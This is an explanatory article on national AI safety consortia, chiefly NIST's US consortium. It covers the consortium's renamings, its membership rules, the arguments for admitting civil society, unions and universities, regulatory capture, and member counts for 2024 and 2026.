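# Civil society, labour unions and universities in national AI safety consortia

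## What a national AI safety consortium is

A national AI safety consortium is a group of outside organisations that help a government agency work out how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and manage their risks. AI companies are the obvious members because they own the systems, but some governments have also admitted universities, civil rights groups and labour bodies. The largest consortium belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST launched it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026.

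The older name, "AI safety institute", refers to a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for judging their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of these institutes. The Wikipedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union among the participants.

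Testing here mostly means giving a model tasks and recording what it can do. The tasks might test whether it can find and exploit a weakness in software, or whether it would give real help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US institute's current duties, which include unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute's staff also assess foreign models. According to NIST, they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026.

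### An agency that measures but does not regulate

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards. It runs time services and supplies reference materials that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. It also helps industry write technical standards, but it cannot order companies to follow them.

The Associated Press contrasted NIST with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The highway agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. NIST can test AI models and publish the results, but its standards are voluntary, and so are the agreements under which AI developers let it examine their models.

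Voluntary guidance works only if somebody adopts it. A company may adopt a NIST method because a customer asks for it, because another agency writes it into a purchasing rule, or because no better method exists. Adoption for any of these reasons is more likely if the people who will use the method helped write it and found it workable. This is one reason for an agency like NIST to work through outside members.

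A consortium also gives the government access to models and expertise it could not afford to develop itself. The most capable models are on company servers, and much of the relevant expertise is in companies and universities. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported.

NIST also needed better ways to measure AI risks. It had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of an AI system, but organisations have to measure those risks to follow the guide. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that founded the consortium, NIST acknowledged that the means of evaluating AI systems needed improvement. It called for "a new measurement science", or roughly, agreed ways of testing so that results from different laboratories examining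 the same system can be compared. At the launch, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said that with any new technology, "we need to know how to measure its capabilities, its limitations, its impacts", in remarks printed by Mission Critical Magazine.

### What members sign, and what they are for

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code lets the government contribute staff, facilities, equipment and other resources but no funds, so members cover their own costs. If the law bars an organisation from signing a CRADA, NIST may admit it under a separate agreement.

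NIST expected members to contribute technical expertise; models, data or products; support for the consortium's infrastructure; or space for visiting researchers and workshops. Expertise alone was enough for membership, which matters for advocacy groups that have no models or laboratories to offer.

The notice also set out nine tasks. NIST listed them without sorting them, but they fall fairly easily into groups:

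- Guidance for those who build or use AI. Members were to develop best practices that could grow into industry standards (task 1), secure ways of developing generative AI (task 3) and tools for authenticating digital content (task 6). Task 3 gave special attention to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones.
- Testing. Here the work was to write benchmarks for what AI systems can do, especially where it could cause harm (task 2), to make testing environments available (task 4), and to develop methods for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system deliberately to find its faults (task 5). Task 5 also covered machine learning techniques that protect private data.
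- The people and organisations around the system. These tasks covered the skills an AI workforce needs (task 7), how people make sense of AI and engage with it in different settings (task 8), and how the various parties depend on one another over a system's life (task 9).

None of the nine tasks mentioned bias or fairness, though NIST included "AI Fairness" among the kinds of expertise it wanted. None dealt with AI's effects on jobs or working conditions either, since task 7 was about workers' ability to manage and test AI. Task 8 was probably the best opening for members outside engineering, but it used the verb "explore", while most of the others used "develop". A civil rights group or a union could take part in this programme, but it would have to argue for its subject within tasks that NIST had framed in other terms.

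### From safety consortium to AI consortium

The notice appeared on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch in February 2024, with more than 200 members. By March 2025 it had more than 280, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. They met to review the year's progress and set research priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

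Those plans soon lost their policy basis. NIST had described the whole project as serving the priorities in Biden's order, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. NIST changed the members' agreement that March. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a reaction from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name.

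The consortium kept its old name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it on 29 May 2026. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* called the announcement the first news about the group "in some time". NIST said that some earlier work would continue, but that the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-developed AI. Six task groups would each work on one subject. NIST (2026) cited a 2020 statute on AI research, a Trump executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead of Biden's order.

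The change of purpose is clearest in a sentence that NIST has reused, with cuts, in each version of its invitation. In 2023 the consortium's techniques and metrics were to "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 they were to "promote the development and use of AI". By October 2026 the wording on the application page had become "promote the development of super intelligence (SI)".

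That last phrase needs a gloss. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" simply as its word for AI, although, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported, some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The institute changed its name again to match, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The consortium did not, so the names have moved out of step:

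| From | The institute | The consortium |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AISIC |
| May 2026 | CAISI | NIST AI Consortium |
| By October 2026 | CAISSI | NIST AI Consortium |

NIST has also changed the list of expertise it wants from members, which may matter more than the names. The list had seventeen entries in 2023 and eleven in October 2026. NIST removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI interaction, socio-technical methods (which treat a system together with the people and institutions around it) and fairness. It added security vulnerabilities and kept workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis. An organisation whose main strength is knowledge of discrimination could still apply, but the form no longer lists its subject.

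Public signs that the renamed consortium has resumed work are hard to find. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from the end of July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", although its May notice had called the research "ongoing". NIST updated the application page on 20 October and was still inviting members. In early December, its list of the institute's news included a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until February 2027, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, but nothing about the consortium.

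This is weaker evidence of inactivity than it looks, because NIST gives the complete list of the consortium's activities only to members, and the amended agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a set statement. The 2023 notice promised "open and transparent" work, but the current application page repeats that sentence without those words. For a few months, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the consortium was active. After that, any activity should become visible, because several of the task groups exist to produce drafts and templates for others to use.

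### The institute, the consortium and the testing agreements

The institute, the consortium and the testing agreements work quite differently, though news reports often conflate them. The institute is a government office whose own staff run tests and write guidance. The consortium is a group of outside organisations that advise and do joint research, and it has no authority over the institute's tests or their results. The testing agreements are deals between the institute and individual AI developers that give government staff access to the developers' models. The institute signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. More followed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

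A company can take part in both. Anthropic, for example, has a testing agreement and appears on the consortium's member list. But the founding notice does not entitle a university or a civil rights group to examine another member's unreleased model, or to see the institute's findings about it. The institute also signs CRADAs outside the consortium, including one with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, so the type of contract does not show which arrangement an organisation has joined.

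The consortium's ties to the institute seem to be weakening. At the launch, the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* placed the consortium under the institute. NIST's 2026 announcement of the renamed group does not mention the institute. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. If the institute's decisions shift to the White House while the consortium stays with NIST's standards staff, a seat in the consortium will bring a member closer to the drafting of standards than to the testing of new models.

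### Members that do not build AI

NIST's current member list is mixed. The entries under the first few letters of the alphabet include Amazon, Apple, Boeing, a seed company, a medical school and a group for Black researchers in AI. Besides companies, the list has three other kinds of member.

A civil society organisation is a non-profit that represents a public interest or a group of people whom AI affects, such as Black in AI. The Bank Policy Institute and BSA | The Software Alliance are also non-profits on the list, but they are not civil society organisations because they represent their member firms.

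A labour union is an organisation of workers that bargains with employers over pay and conditions. Many writers count unions as part of civil society, but a union answers to a defined membership, and it learns about new technology from people who have to work with it. The US consortium admitted a single labour body.

Universities, including medical schools such as Baylor College of Medicine, are the least clear-cut of the three groups. A university may build its own AI models or take research money from the companies whose products it studies, and it does not normally claim to represent anyone. It can offer expertise in designing tests and judging whether the results mean anything.

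## Why a government would admit members that do not build AI

A government has four main reasons to want members other than AI companies. Such members may know things that developers do not, offset industry's influence over the agency, make the results easier for the public to accept, and make the guidance easier for its users to adopt. When US officials set up the consortium, they openly gave the knowledge and adoption reasons and came close to giving the one about public acceptance, but they did not mention industry's influence.

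In the 2023 founding notice, NIST wrote that keeping the public safe would require "guardrails informed by community stakeholders across various levels of our society". NIST director Laurie Locascio promised to work with "impacted communities" in a statement printed in ASME's *NIST Launches AI Safety Consortium*. At the launch, she called for "a diversity of thought, of experiences, of expertise", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. She added that NIST's inclusive way of working "helps to increase buy-in" so that its guidance is "widely implemented".

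Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo instead emphasised working with companies. FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders* reported her saying that the institute could not work in a bubble "separate from industry and what's happening in the real world". Much of what officials said in 2024 was an argument for having a consortium at all, and only part of it concerned members that do not build AI.

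### Knowledge that developers lack

A developer knows how it built a model and how the model scores on the company's own tests, but it knows much less about what happens once a landlord or a hospital starts using the model, especially to people who never use it themselves. Someone who loses a flat because of a faulty screening program is not the developer's customer, and may never find out that a program was involved.

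Some evidence suggests that developers rarely ask such people. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. In the survey, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Companies mostly brought in outsiders to try prototypes or test usability, usually after deciding what the system was for. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the percentages are rough, but the gaps are large.

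One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said management cared only about bad press. The company already knew about the risks, so an outside member would have been useful mainly for making them harder to ignore.

The main objection to broad membership is that it dilutes technical work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon takes chemists and security specialists, and a tenants' association has little to add. Britain's government chose a narrow focus in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune,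 2025). In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise wanted evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

Critics reply that a narrow focus leaves no one to measure real harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The objection is strong for some subjects and weak for others. A consortium that writes only tests for weapons risks can do without most civil society members, but one that also writes guidance on documenting or deploying ordinary AI systems probably needs them, since many failures of those systems depend on where people use them.

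A member organisation such as a civil rights group is a proxy for the people it speaks for, and its knowledge is only as good as its contact with them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a study of projects that tried to involve outsiders, found that such projects often relied on proxies instead of the stakeholders themselves.

### From noticing a hazard to changing practice

A member changes results only if it meets four conditions:

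- it knows something that the others do not;
- it can say it;
- it gets it into a text or a test;
- that text or test changes what someone does.

The chances of meeting each of these conditions are multiplied together, so the effect of a new member can shrink quickly. Suppose a type of AI system has 100 hazards worth finding, and the companies in a consortium all miss the same 40, perhaps because they all test their systems on office workers. Adding another company that tests the same way would still leave those 40 hazards unfound.

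Now add an independent observer who would notice any given hazard 30% of the time. The observer notices 12 of the 40, which cuts the number missed to 28. If half of those findings enter the guidance, 6 are left. If the guidance then changes practice half the time, 3 are left. As a calculation:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

The consortium's knowledge has improved by 12 percentage points, but practice has improved by only 3. Even the 3-point gain depends on the observer always being able to report what it notices. If confidentiality rules or a lack of staff time kept it from reporting half the time, the gain would be 1.5 points.

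The 30% figure matters most, and it depends on the observer being independent, meaning as likely to notice a hazard the companies missed as one they found. This assumption may overstate what the observer would notice, because some hazards are hard for everybody to see, and an observer who learned about AI from the companies' own publications will tend to overlook what the companies overlook. It may also understate it, if the observer works with exactly the people whom the companies never test. The table changes only this number.

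| Chance that the observer notices a hazard the companies missed | Hazards still missed, of 100 | Gain in knowledge | Gain in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (same blind spot) | 40 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 36 | 4 points | 1 point |
| 30% (independent) | 28 | 12 points | 3 points |
| 60% (knows the blind spot well) | 16 | 24 points | 6 points |

This arithmetic does not depend on the observer being a non-profit. A company from another industry could do just as well if it looked in different places, and a university could do badly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes academic AI research as deeply entangled with industry and cites a policy proposal by seventeen researchers, five of whom had company affiliations they did not disclose in it.

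Adding more observers doesn't help much by itself either. A second observer would cut the number of missed hazards from 28 to about 20 if it were independent of both the first observer and the companies, but would leave it at 28 if it shared the first observer's blind spot. The example also leaves out drawbacks, such as delay, and treats all hazards as equally serious, so handling three more hazards out of 100 could matter a great deal or very little.

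### A counterweight to industry

The argument for a counterweight comes from people outside government who worry about regulatory capture. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, expressed nearly the opposite idea at the launch, where he wanted everyone "rowing in the same direction", according to the Department of Commerce.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policy that industry did not influence, and lobbying that leads to good policy. The usual explanation is that a rule may matter enormously to a few companies but only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies put far more effort into shaping it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology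 changes fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

NIST makes no binding rules, so capture in the strict sense is less of a danger there than at a regulator, but companies could still steer it towards measurements that suit them. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems get attention, as an important channel for industry influence. In an example close to NIST's own work, an AI ethics researcher said that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, though in the researcher's view it covers almost none of the problems. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. The sample was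 small and not random.

Consortia can themselves be a means of regulatory capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including standard-setting by consortia that leave out other relevant stakeholders. The team counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, but the count involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences by discussion. A quarter of the articles also came from a collection the team had built while studying capture. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but the team did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

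Universities and civil society organisations seem able to supply written evidence to weigh against industry's case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI, using language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, although this count does not measure the quality of the sources. The study found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to swamp agencies with technical information, but companies have other channels, such as lobbying.

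Members that do not build AI also have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capture by the regulated industry is far from the only risk, because AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the health and education sectors. A broad consortium therefore replaces one set of interested parties with several, but several are easier for an agency to handle because their interests conflict, which gives each a reason to point out weaknesses in the others' evidence. This works only if the agency has enough expertise to judge between them, and Wei and colleagues put building such expertise in government among the most urgent remedies for capture.

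The objection about politicisation is harder to answer. Advocacy groups take positions on contested questions, and a new administration may see their presence as proof that the whole effort is partisan. When Lutnick remade the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. He was talking about the institute, not the consortium's members, but a body that looks political is an easier target for such complaints. Still, leaving the advocates out would not make the work neutral. That same month, NIST (2025) described the remade institute as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government, and giving it that role is also a political choice.

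### Public acceptance and token participation

Some questions in AI testing are not purely technical. Where to set a test's pass mark, for example, depends partly on how much harm is tolerable and who would suffer it. People may be more willing to accept the decision if someone they trust took part in it. NIST's officials did not say quite this, but Locascio's assurance at the launch that "all voices are heard" suggests similar reasoning. The idea is common in guidance on responsible AI. Kallina and colleagues read 56 such documents from 29 organisations, and 16 of the organisations linked outside involvement to public understanding and trust.

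Admitting these members could give the agency the appearance of consent without giving them any influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", which they had seen in fields such as international development and city planning. For example, when cities began to require public workshops before approving building projects, the workshops could be merely for show, with experts ignoring what people recommended. The paper is a conceptual critique and does not measure how often this happens. But some AI developers recognise the problem. Two interviewees in *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, brought up the term themselves.

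Planners have long described token participation using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. On the bottom rungs, officials merely manage dissent. On the middle rungs they invite views but keep all the decisions, and higher up they share power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and describes participation as "a distribution of power, not a count of attendees". The US consortium is probably on the middle rungs, since its members advise but do not decide.

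Membership does not guarantee equal access to officials either. On launch day, Raimondo moderated a roundtable with consortium members. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium* names seven companies, the non-profit EqualAI and the University of Maryland, but no union or civil rights group. The department had described the event as a meeting with leading developers and deployers, so the roundtable shows little about the consortium's ordinary work.

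Defenders of broad membership can fairly argue that advice without a vote may still change a text, since NIST's staff might adopt a good suggestion on its merits. But outsiders need some way to tell whether this happens or the consultation is only for show. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record what participants contributed and what changed as a result. NIST could keep a simple version without much difficulty by publishing each suggestion with its response. Without some such record, a group that joins lends its name to work that the people it represents cannot inspect.

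### Adoption and delay

The reason Locascio stated most plainly was adoption, which matters to an agency whose guidance is voluntary. Organisations that buy AI systems use such guidance too. A hospital, for example, has to fit NIST's advice into its own procedures, which its staff then have to follow on a busy ward. People who do that work can tell the drafters which steps nobody will carry out. The Department of Commerce's launch announcement listed state and local governments as members, along with "representatives of professions with deep engagement in AI's use today".

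A less attractive reason to seek buy-in is to defuse opposition. Sloane and colleagues point out that designers have often turned to participation when they expected resistance, and that development agencies have used it to overcome local opposition to their schemes. If the guidance would have been the same without the members, their role is to help sell it. They may reasonably refuse, and adoption may suffer if they do.

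The practical objection is that more members means more meetings and more disagreement, while the models under test keep changing. Wei and colleagues, who favour wider access for civil society, concede that engagement can slow policy down and that nobody has a settled method for avoiding this. But much of the delay comes from size. A consortium of more than 200 companies would be slow too, and a few unions and civil rights groups would make it only slightly larger. They are more likely to cause delay by disputing what the work is for. That dispute causes less delay if it happens early, before the drafters have built a test around one answer. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought the stage before a first draft might be the most important, because that is when the framing is fixed and when powerful companies may be most involved.

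## How members are chosen, and who joined and left

A broad consortium brings the benefits claimed for it only if the right outsiders join. Membership of NIST's consortium depends largely on who applies. NIST asks what an organisation can contribute and whether it will sign a contract, but it has no rule about how to divide membership among companies, universities and groups that represent the public.

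### From letter to contract

An applicant begins with a letter of interest. NIST asks for contact details, the role the organisation would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. It does not ask whom the organisation represents or who funds it. NIST estimates that its web form takes about five minutes, so the application itself should not deter a small charity.

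The expertise has to fall within NIST's list of fields. Fairness is no longer on the list, so a civil rights group's best options are probably governance or data documentation. A union has much the same options as before, such as workforce skills or economic analysis, though neither field is really about working conditions.

NIST then selects from the complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". The order of arrival matters only if places run out, and NIST set no maximum in its 2023 notice or its 2026 announcement. Even so, it did not admit everyone. NIST received more than 600 letters in the 75 days to 15 January 2024, but had only a little over 280 members by March 2025. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) told applicants that they would hear whether NIST had "selected or declined" them, so the order of arrival was not the only criterion.

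This limits what anyone can learn from the member lists, which show only who completed the process. If the lists include few organisations of a given type, few may have applied, NIST may have turned them down, or they may have given up before signing.

NIST was still not accepting new letters of interest in June 2025, and it reopened applications only in May 2026. Organisations that missed the first deadline therefore had to wait more than two years to apply, while existing members did all the work. This probably favoured organisations with staff who follow federal notices. NIST now accepts letters at any time and expects to review them about twice a year.

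Since the reopening, NIST has also said, in its FAQ of July 2026, that staff screen and verify every applicant under "internal processes and procedures" before inviting it to sign. The FAQ does not describe those procedures. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply. Individuals cannot apply because every member must be a legal entity. An independent researcher or an informal network of gig workers would need an incorporated body to join on their behalf.

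The last step is the CRADA, which someone with authority to bind the organisation must sign. It must name everyone who will take part, including those who help only informally or briefly. Anyone added later has to wait until NIST returns a signed amendment. A large company can manage during the wait, but a charity whose only AI specialist leaves may have no one taking part for a while.

### No rule on the mix of members

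NIST said in its 2023 notice that work would start once the letters covered "all the necessary components and capabilities". This was the closest the notice came to setting a requirement for the membership as a whole. The requirement concerns skills, so a consortium made up entirely of technology companies could meet it if they had the right specialists between them.

Congress has considered setting the consortium's membership in law, but the proposals would have changed it little. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), which did not become law, would have required a consortium drawn from universities and researchers, federal laboratories, private industry and civil society. It set no proportions for these groups and did not mention labour. More usefully, it would have required a report to Congress within two years on what the members had contributed.

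The U.S. House of Representatives' newer *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) drops the consortium. The director of a new AI centre would instead "seek to consult" outsiders of the director's own choosing, including small businesses, academics and non-profits. The draft defines a non-profit by section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charities. Unions generally come under a different section, so they would not count as non-profits, although a research institute founded by unions might. The director could still consult a union, since the list of groups is not exhaustive, but nothing in the text would prompt it.

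### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets a balance rule for outside advisers. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) covers any committee, task force or similar group that an agency establishes or uses "to obtain advice or recommendations". The committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. The law also requires safeguards against improper influence by the appointing agency or any special interest.

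Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency that sets up a committee on its own authority must put its criteria for a balanced membership in writing. It should consider which groups the committee's advice might affect, work out which points of view it needs, and conduct "broad outreach" to find them. The committee also needs a charter and normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), committees under the Act must also open their meetings and records to the public.

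Whether the Act covers the consortium is less clear than one might expect. An agency created the consortium and manages it, and the aims on NIST's earlier consortium page included to "identify and recommend" ways for members to share technology and data. That sounds like advice. But several of the exclusions in the regulations also seem to fit:

- Groups whose members advise officials individually are outside the Act, as are groups that meet to exchange facts. A task group in which each member sends NIST its own comments would probably qualify.
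- So are meetings in which an agency is "assisting the private sector in developing guidance for itself". This describes much of NIST's work on voluntary standards fairly well.
- Committees that are mainly operational are also outside, and joint research might seem operational. This exclusion is a poorer fit, though, because the regulations tie operational work to functions that a statute or the president has specifically authorised, such as carrying out government decisions.

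Neither the Act's exemptions nor the examples in the regulations mention research consortia or CRADAs. Stuessy and Marchsteiner write that coverage often depends on the individual case, and that if the founding document does not address it, the head of the agency or the courts would probably decide. NIST's founding notice does not mention the Act and cites the CRADA statute and NIST's own research powers as its legal basis.

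NIST evidently runs the consortium as though the Act does not apply. For example, it gives the complete list of activities only to members, which would be hard to reconcile with open meetings and public records. That position looks reasonable as long as members do research together or comment separately. It would look weaker if a task group met regularly and sent NIST recommendations that the whole group had agreed on.

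Coverage by the Act would not guarantee any group a seat. The Act sets no quotas, and an excluded group could not sue under the regulations, which expressly create no enforceable right. Coverage would help in practice by requiring NIST to write down, before choosing members, which points of view it wanted and why. NIST currently publishes only a list of technical fields, so readers have to infer from the membership which points of view it wants.

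### Counting the members

NIST has published member lists for February 2024 and October 2026. The first has 225 lines and the second has 190, but each includes three duplicates. These are Humane Intelligence, the University at Buffalo and the University of Oklahoma in 2024, and Duquesne University, the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo in 2026. One line in 2026 names both Kaiser, a health-care group, and the accounting firm KPMG, which were separate members in 2024 and are counted separately here. This leaves 222 organisations in 2024 and 188 in 2026.

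The lists are alphabetical and do not sort members by type, so any breakdown depends on coding rules. The table uses these:

- Companies include law firms, consultancies, and health-care providers and insurers, even where these are non-profit. Trade associations are bodies whose members are mainly companies.
- Universities include medical schools and any institute, laboratory or foundation attached to a university. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is therefore a university entry, not a think tank.
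- Civil society organisations include non-profits that serve or study the public or an affected group, as well as those that speak for them.
- AI safety research groups are independent groups concerned mainly with the risks or governance of advanced AI, including some that also campaign, such as the Future of Life Institute.
- Public bodies are government agencies and public libraries.
- Other non-profits are general think tanks, contract research institutes, professional and standards bodies, technical projects, and groups that mix companies with other kinds of member, such as the Partnership on AI.

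| Type | February 2024 | On the 2024 list only | On the 2026 list only | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 131 (59%) | 54 | 35 | 112 (60%) |
| Universities | 36 (16%) | 8 | 13 | 41 (22%) |
| Civil society organisations | 18 (8%) | 13 | 2 | 7 (4%) |
| AI safety research groups | 8 (4%) | 1 | 3 | 10 (5%) |
| Labour bodies | 1 (under 1%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public bodies | 4 (2%) | 2 | 1 | 3 (2%) |
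| Other non-profits | 24 (11%) | 10 | 1 | 15 (8%) |
| Total | 222 | 89 | 55 | 188 |

Companies and trade associations made up about three fifths of the members under both names, so industry's share barely changed when the consortium's purpose changed in 2026. The number of universities and AI safety groups rose while the consortium shrank, and the number of civil society organisations fell from 18 to 7.

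Of the original 222 members, 89 (40%) are missing from the later list. Among civil society organisations, 13 of 18 (72%) are missing, compared with 41% of companies and 22% of universities.

Some of these classifications are debatable. EqualAI works closely with companies, and Humane Intelligence mostly organises tests of AI systems, yet both count here as civil society. The direction of the result does not depend on such cases, because the total would still have fallen from 42 to 22 if all the "other non-profits" were counted as civil society too.

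A count of members also gives a university with a large AI laboratory the same weight as a charity with one policy analyst, and it doesn't show who attends meetings. Some losses matter more than others. For example, losing one of several privacy groups matters less than losing the only member that hears from a particular group of people.

### Who is missing, and what the lists cannot explain

The only labour body in 2024 was the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main federation of American unions. It is not on the 2026 list, and no other labour body has replaced it. NIST had marked it as a provisional member, along with the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, without explaining the term. Two of those five, the health coalition and a Thomson Reuters company, are still members. The labour institute may have left, or it may never have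 become a full member.

Several prominent civil society groups are also absent in 2026. They include Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Two civil rights organisations have gone as well: the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which had joined through its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, and UnidosUS, which represents Latinos. The seven that NIST lists now are:

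- Black in AI
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Future of Privacy Forum
- Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership
- National Fair Housing Alliance
- Queer in AI
- World Privacy Forum

Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum were not on the 2024 list. Three of the seven organizations work mainly on privacy and digital rights. The National Fair Housing Alliance is the only one that focuses mainly on discrimination in a particular market.

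Stanford, Princeton and New York University are no longer on the list, while the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley, are new. The companies that dropped off include Accenture, Bank of America, Databricks, Hugging Face, Pfizer and Visa, and the new ones include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and SpaceXAI. A political explanation for the civil society departures would also have to account for the 54 companies and trade associations that dropped off.

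NIST gives no reason for any of these absences. It says continuing members did not have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new direction. Some members may have refused to sign because of the new direction or the amendment's limits on public statements. Others may still have been negotiating in October, since in late July NIST was still telling members how to get errors in their draft amendments corrected. NIST had sent the drafts to original members "with active CRADAs", which suggests that some agreements had already lapsed. Some organisations may also have closed, merged or lost the one employee who cared about the project. The lists are consistent with all of these explanations, and the reason may differ between members.

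The two lists also miss changes that happened between them. Membership rose above 280 in that period, so the consortium has lost about a third of its members since its peak. An organisation that joined in mid-2024 and left in 2025 would appear on neither list. The 55 organisations new to the second list did not necessarily join after the consortium was renamed, because NIST continued after the launch to admit organisations that had applied before the January 2024 deadline. Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum may have been among them, so their presence in 2026 is weak evidence that NIST's new invitation attracted civil society.

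### Other ways to choose

South Korea's consortium is much smaller and does not try to represent the public. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reported that 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum of understanding at the institute's opening in November 2024. The signatories included the technology firms Naver, KT and Kakao, as well as Seoul National University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Korea University. The institute's first head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hold them back, and would not act as a regulator.

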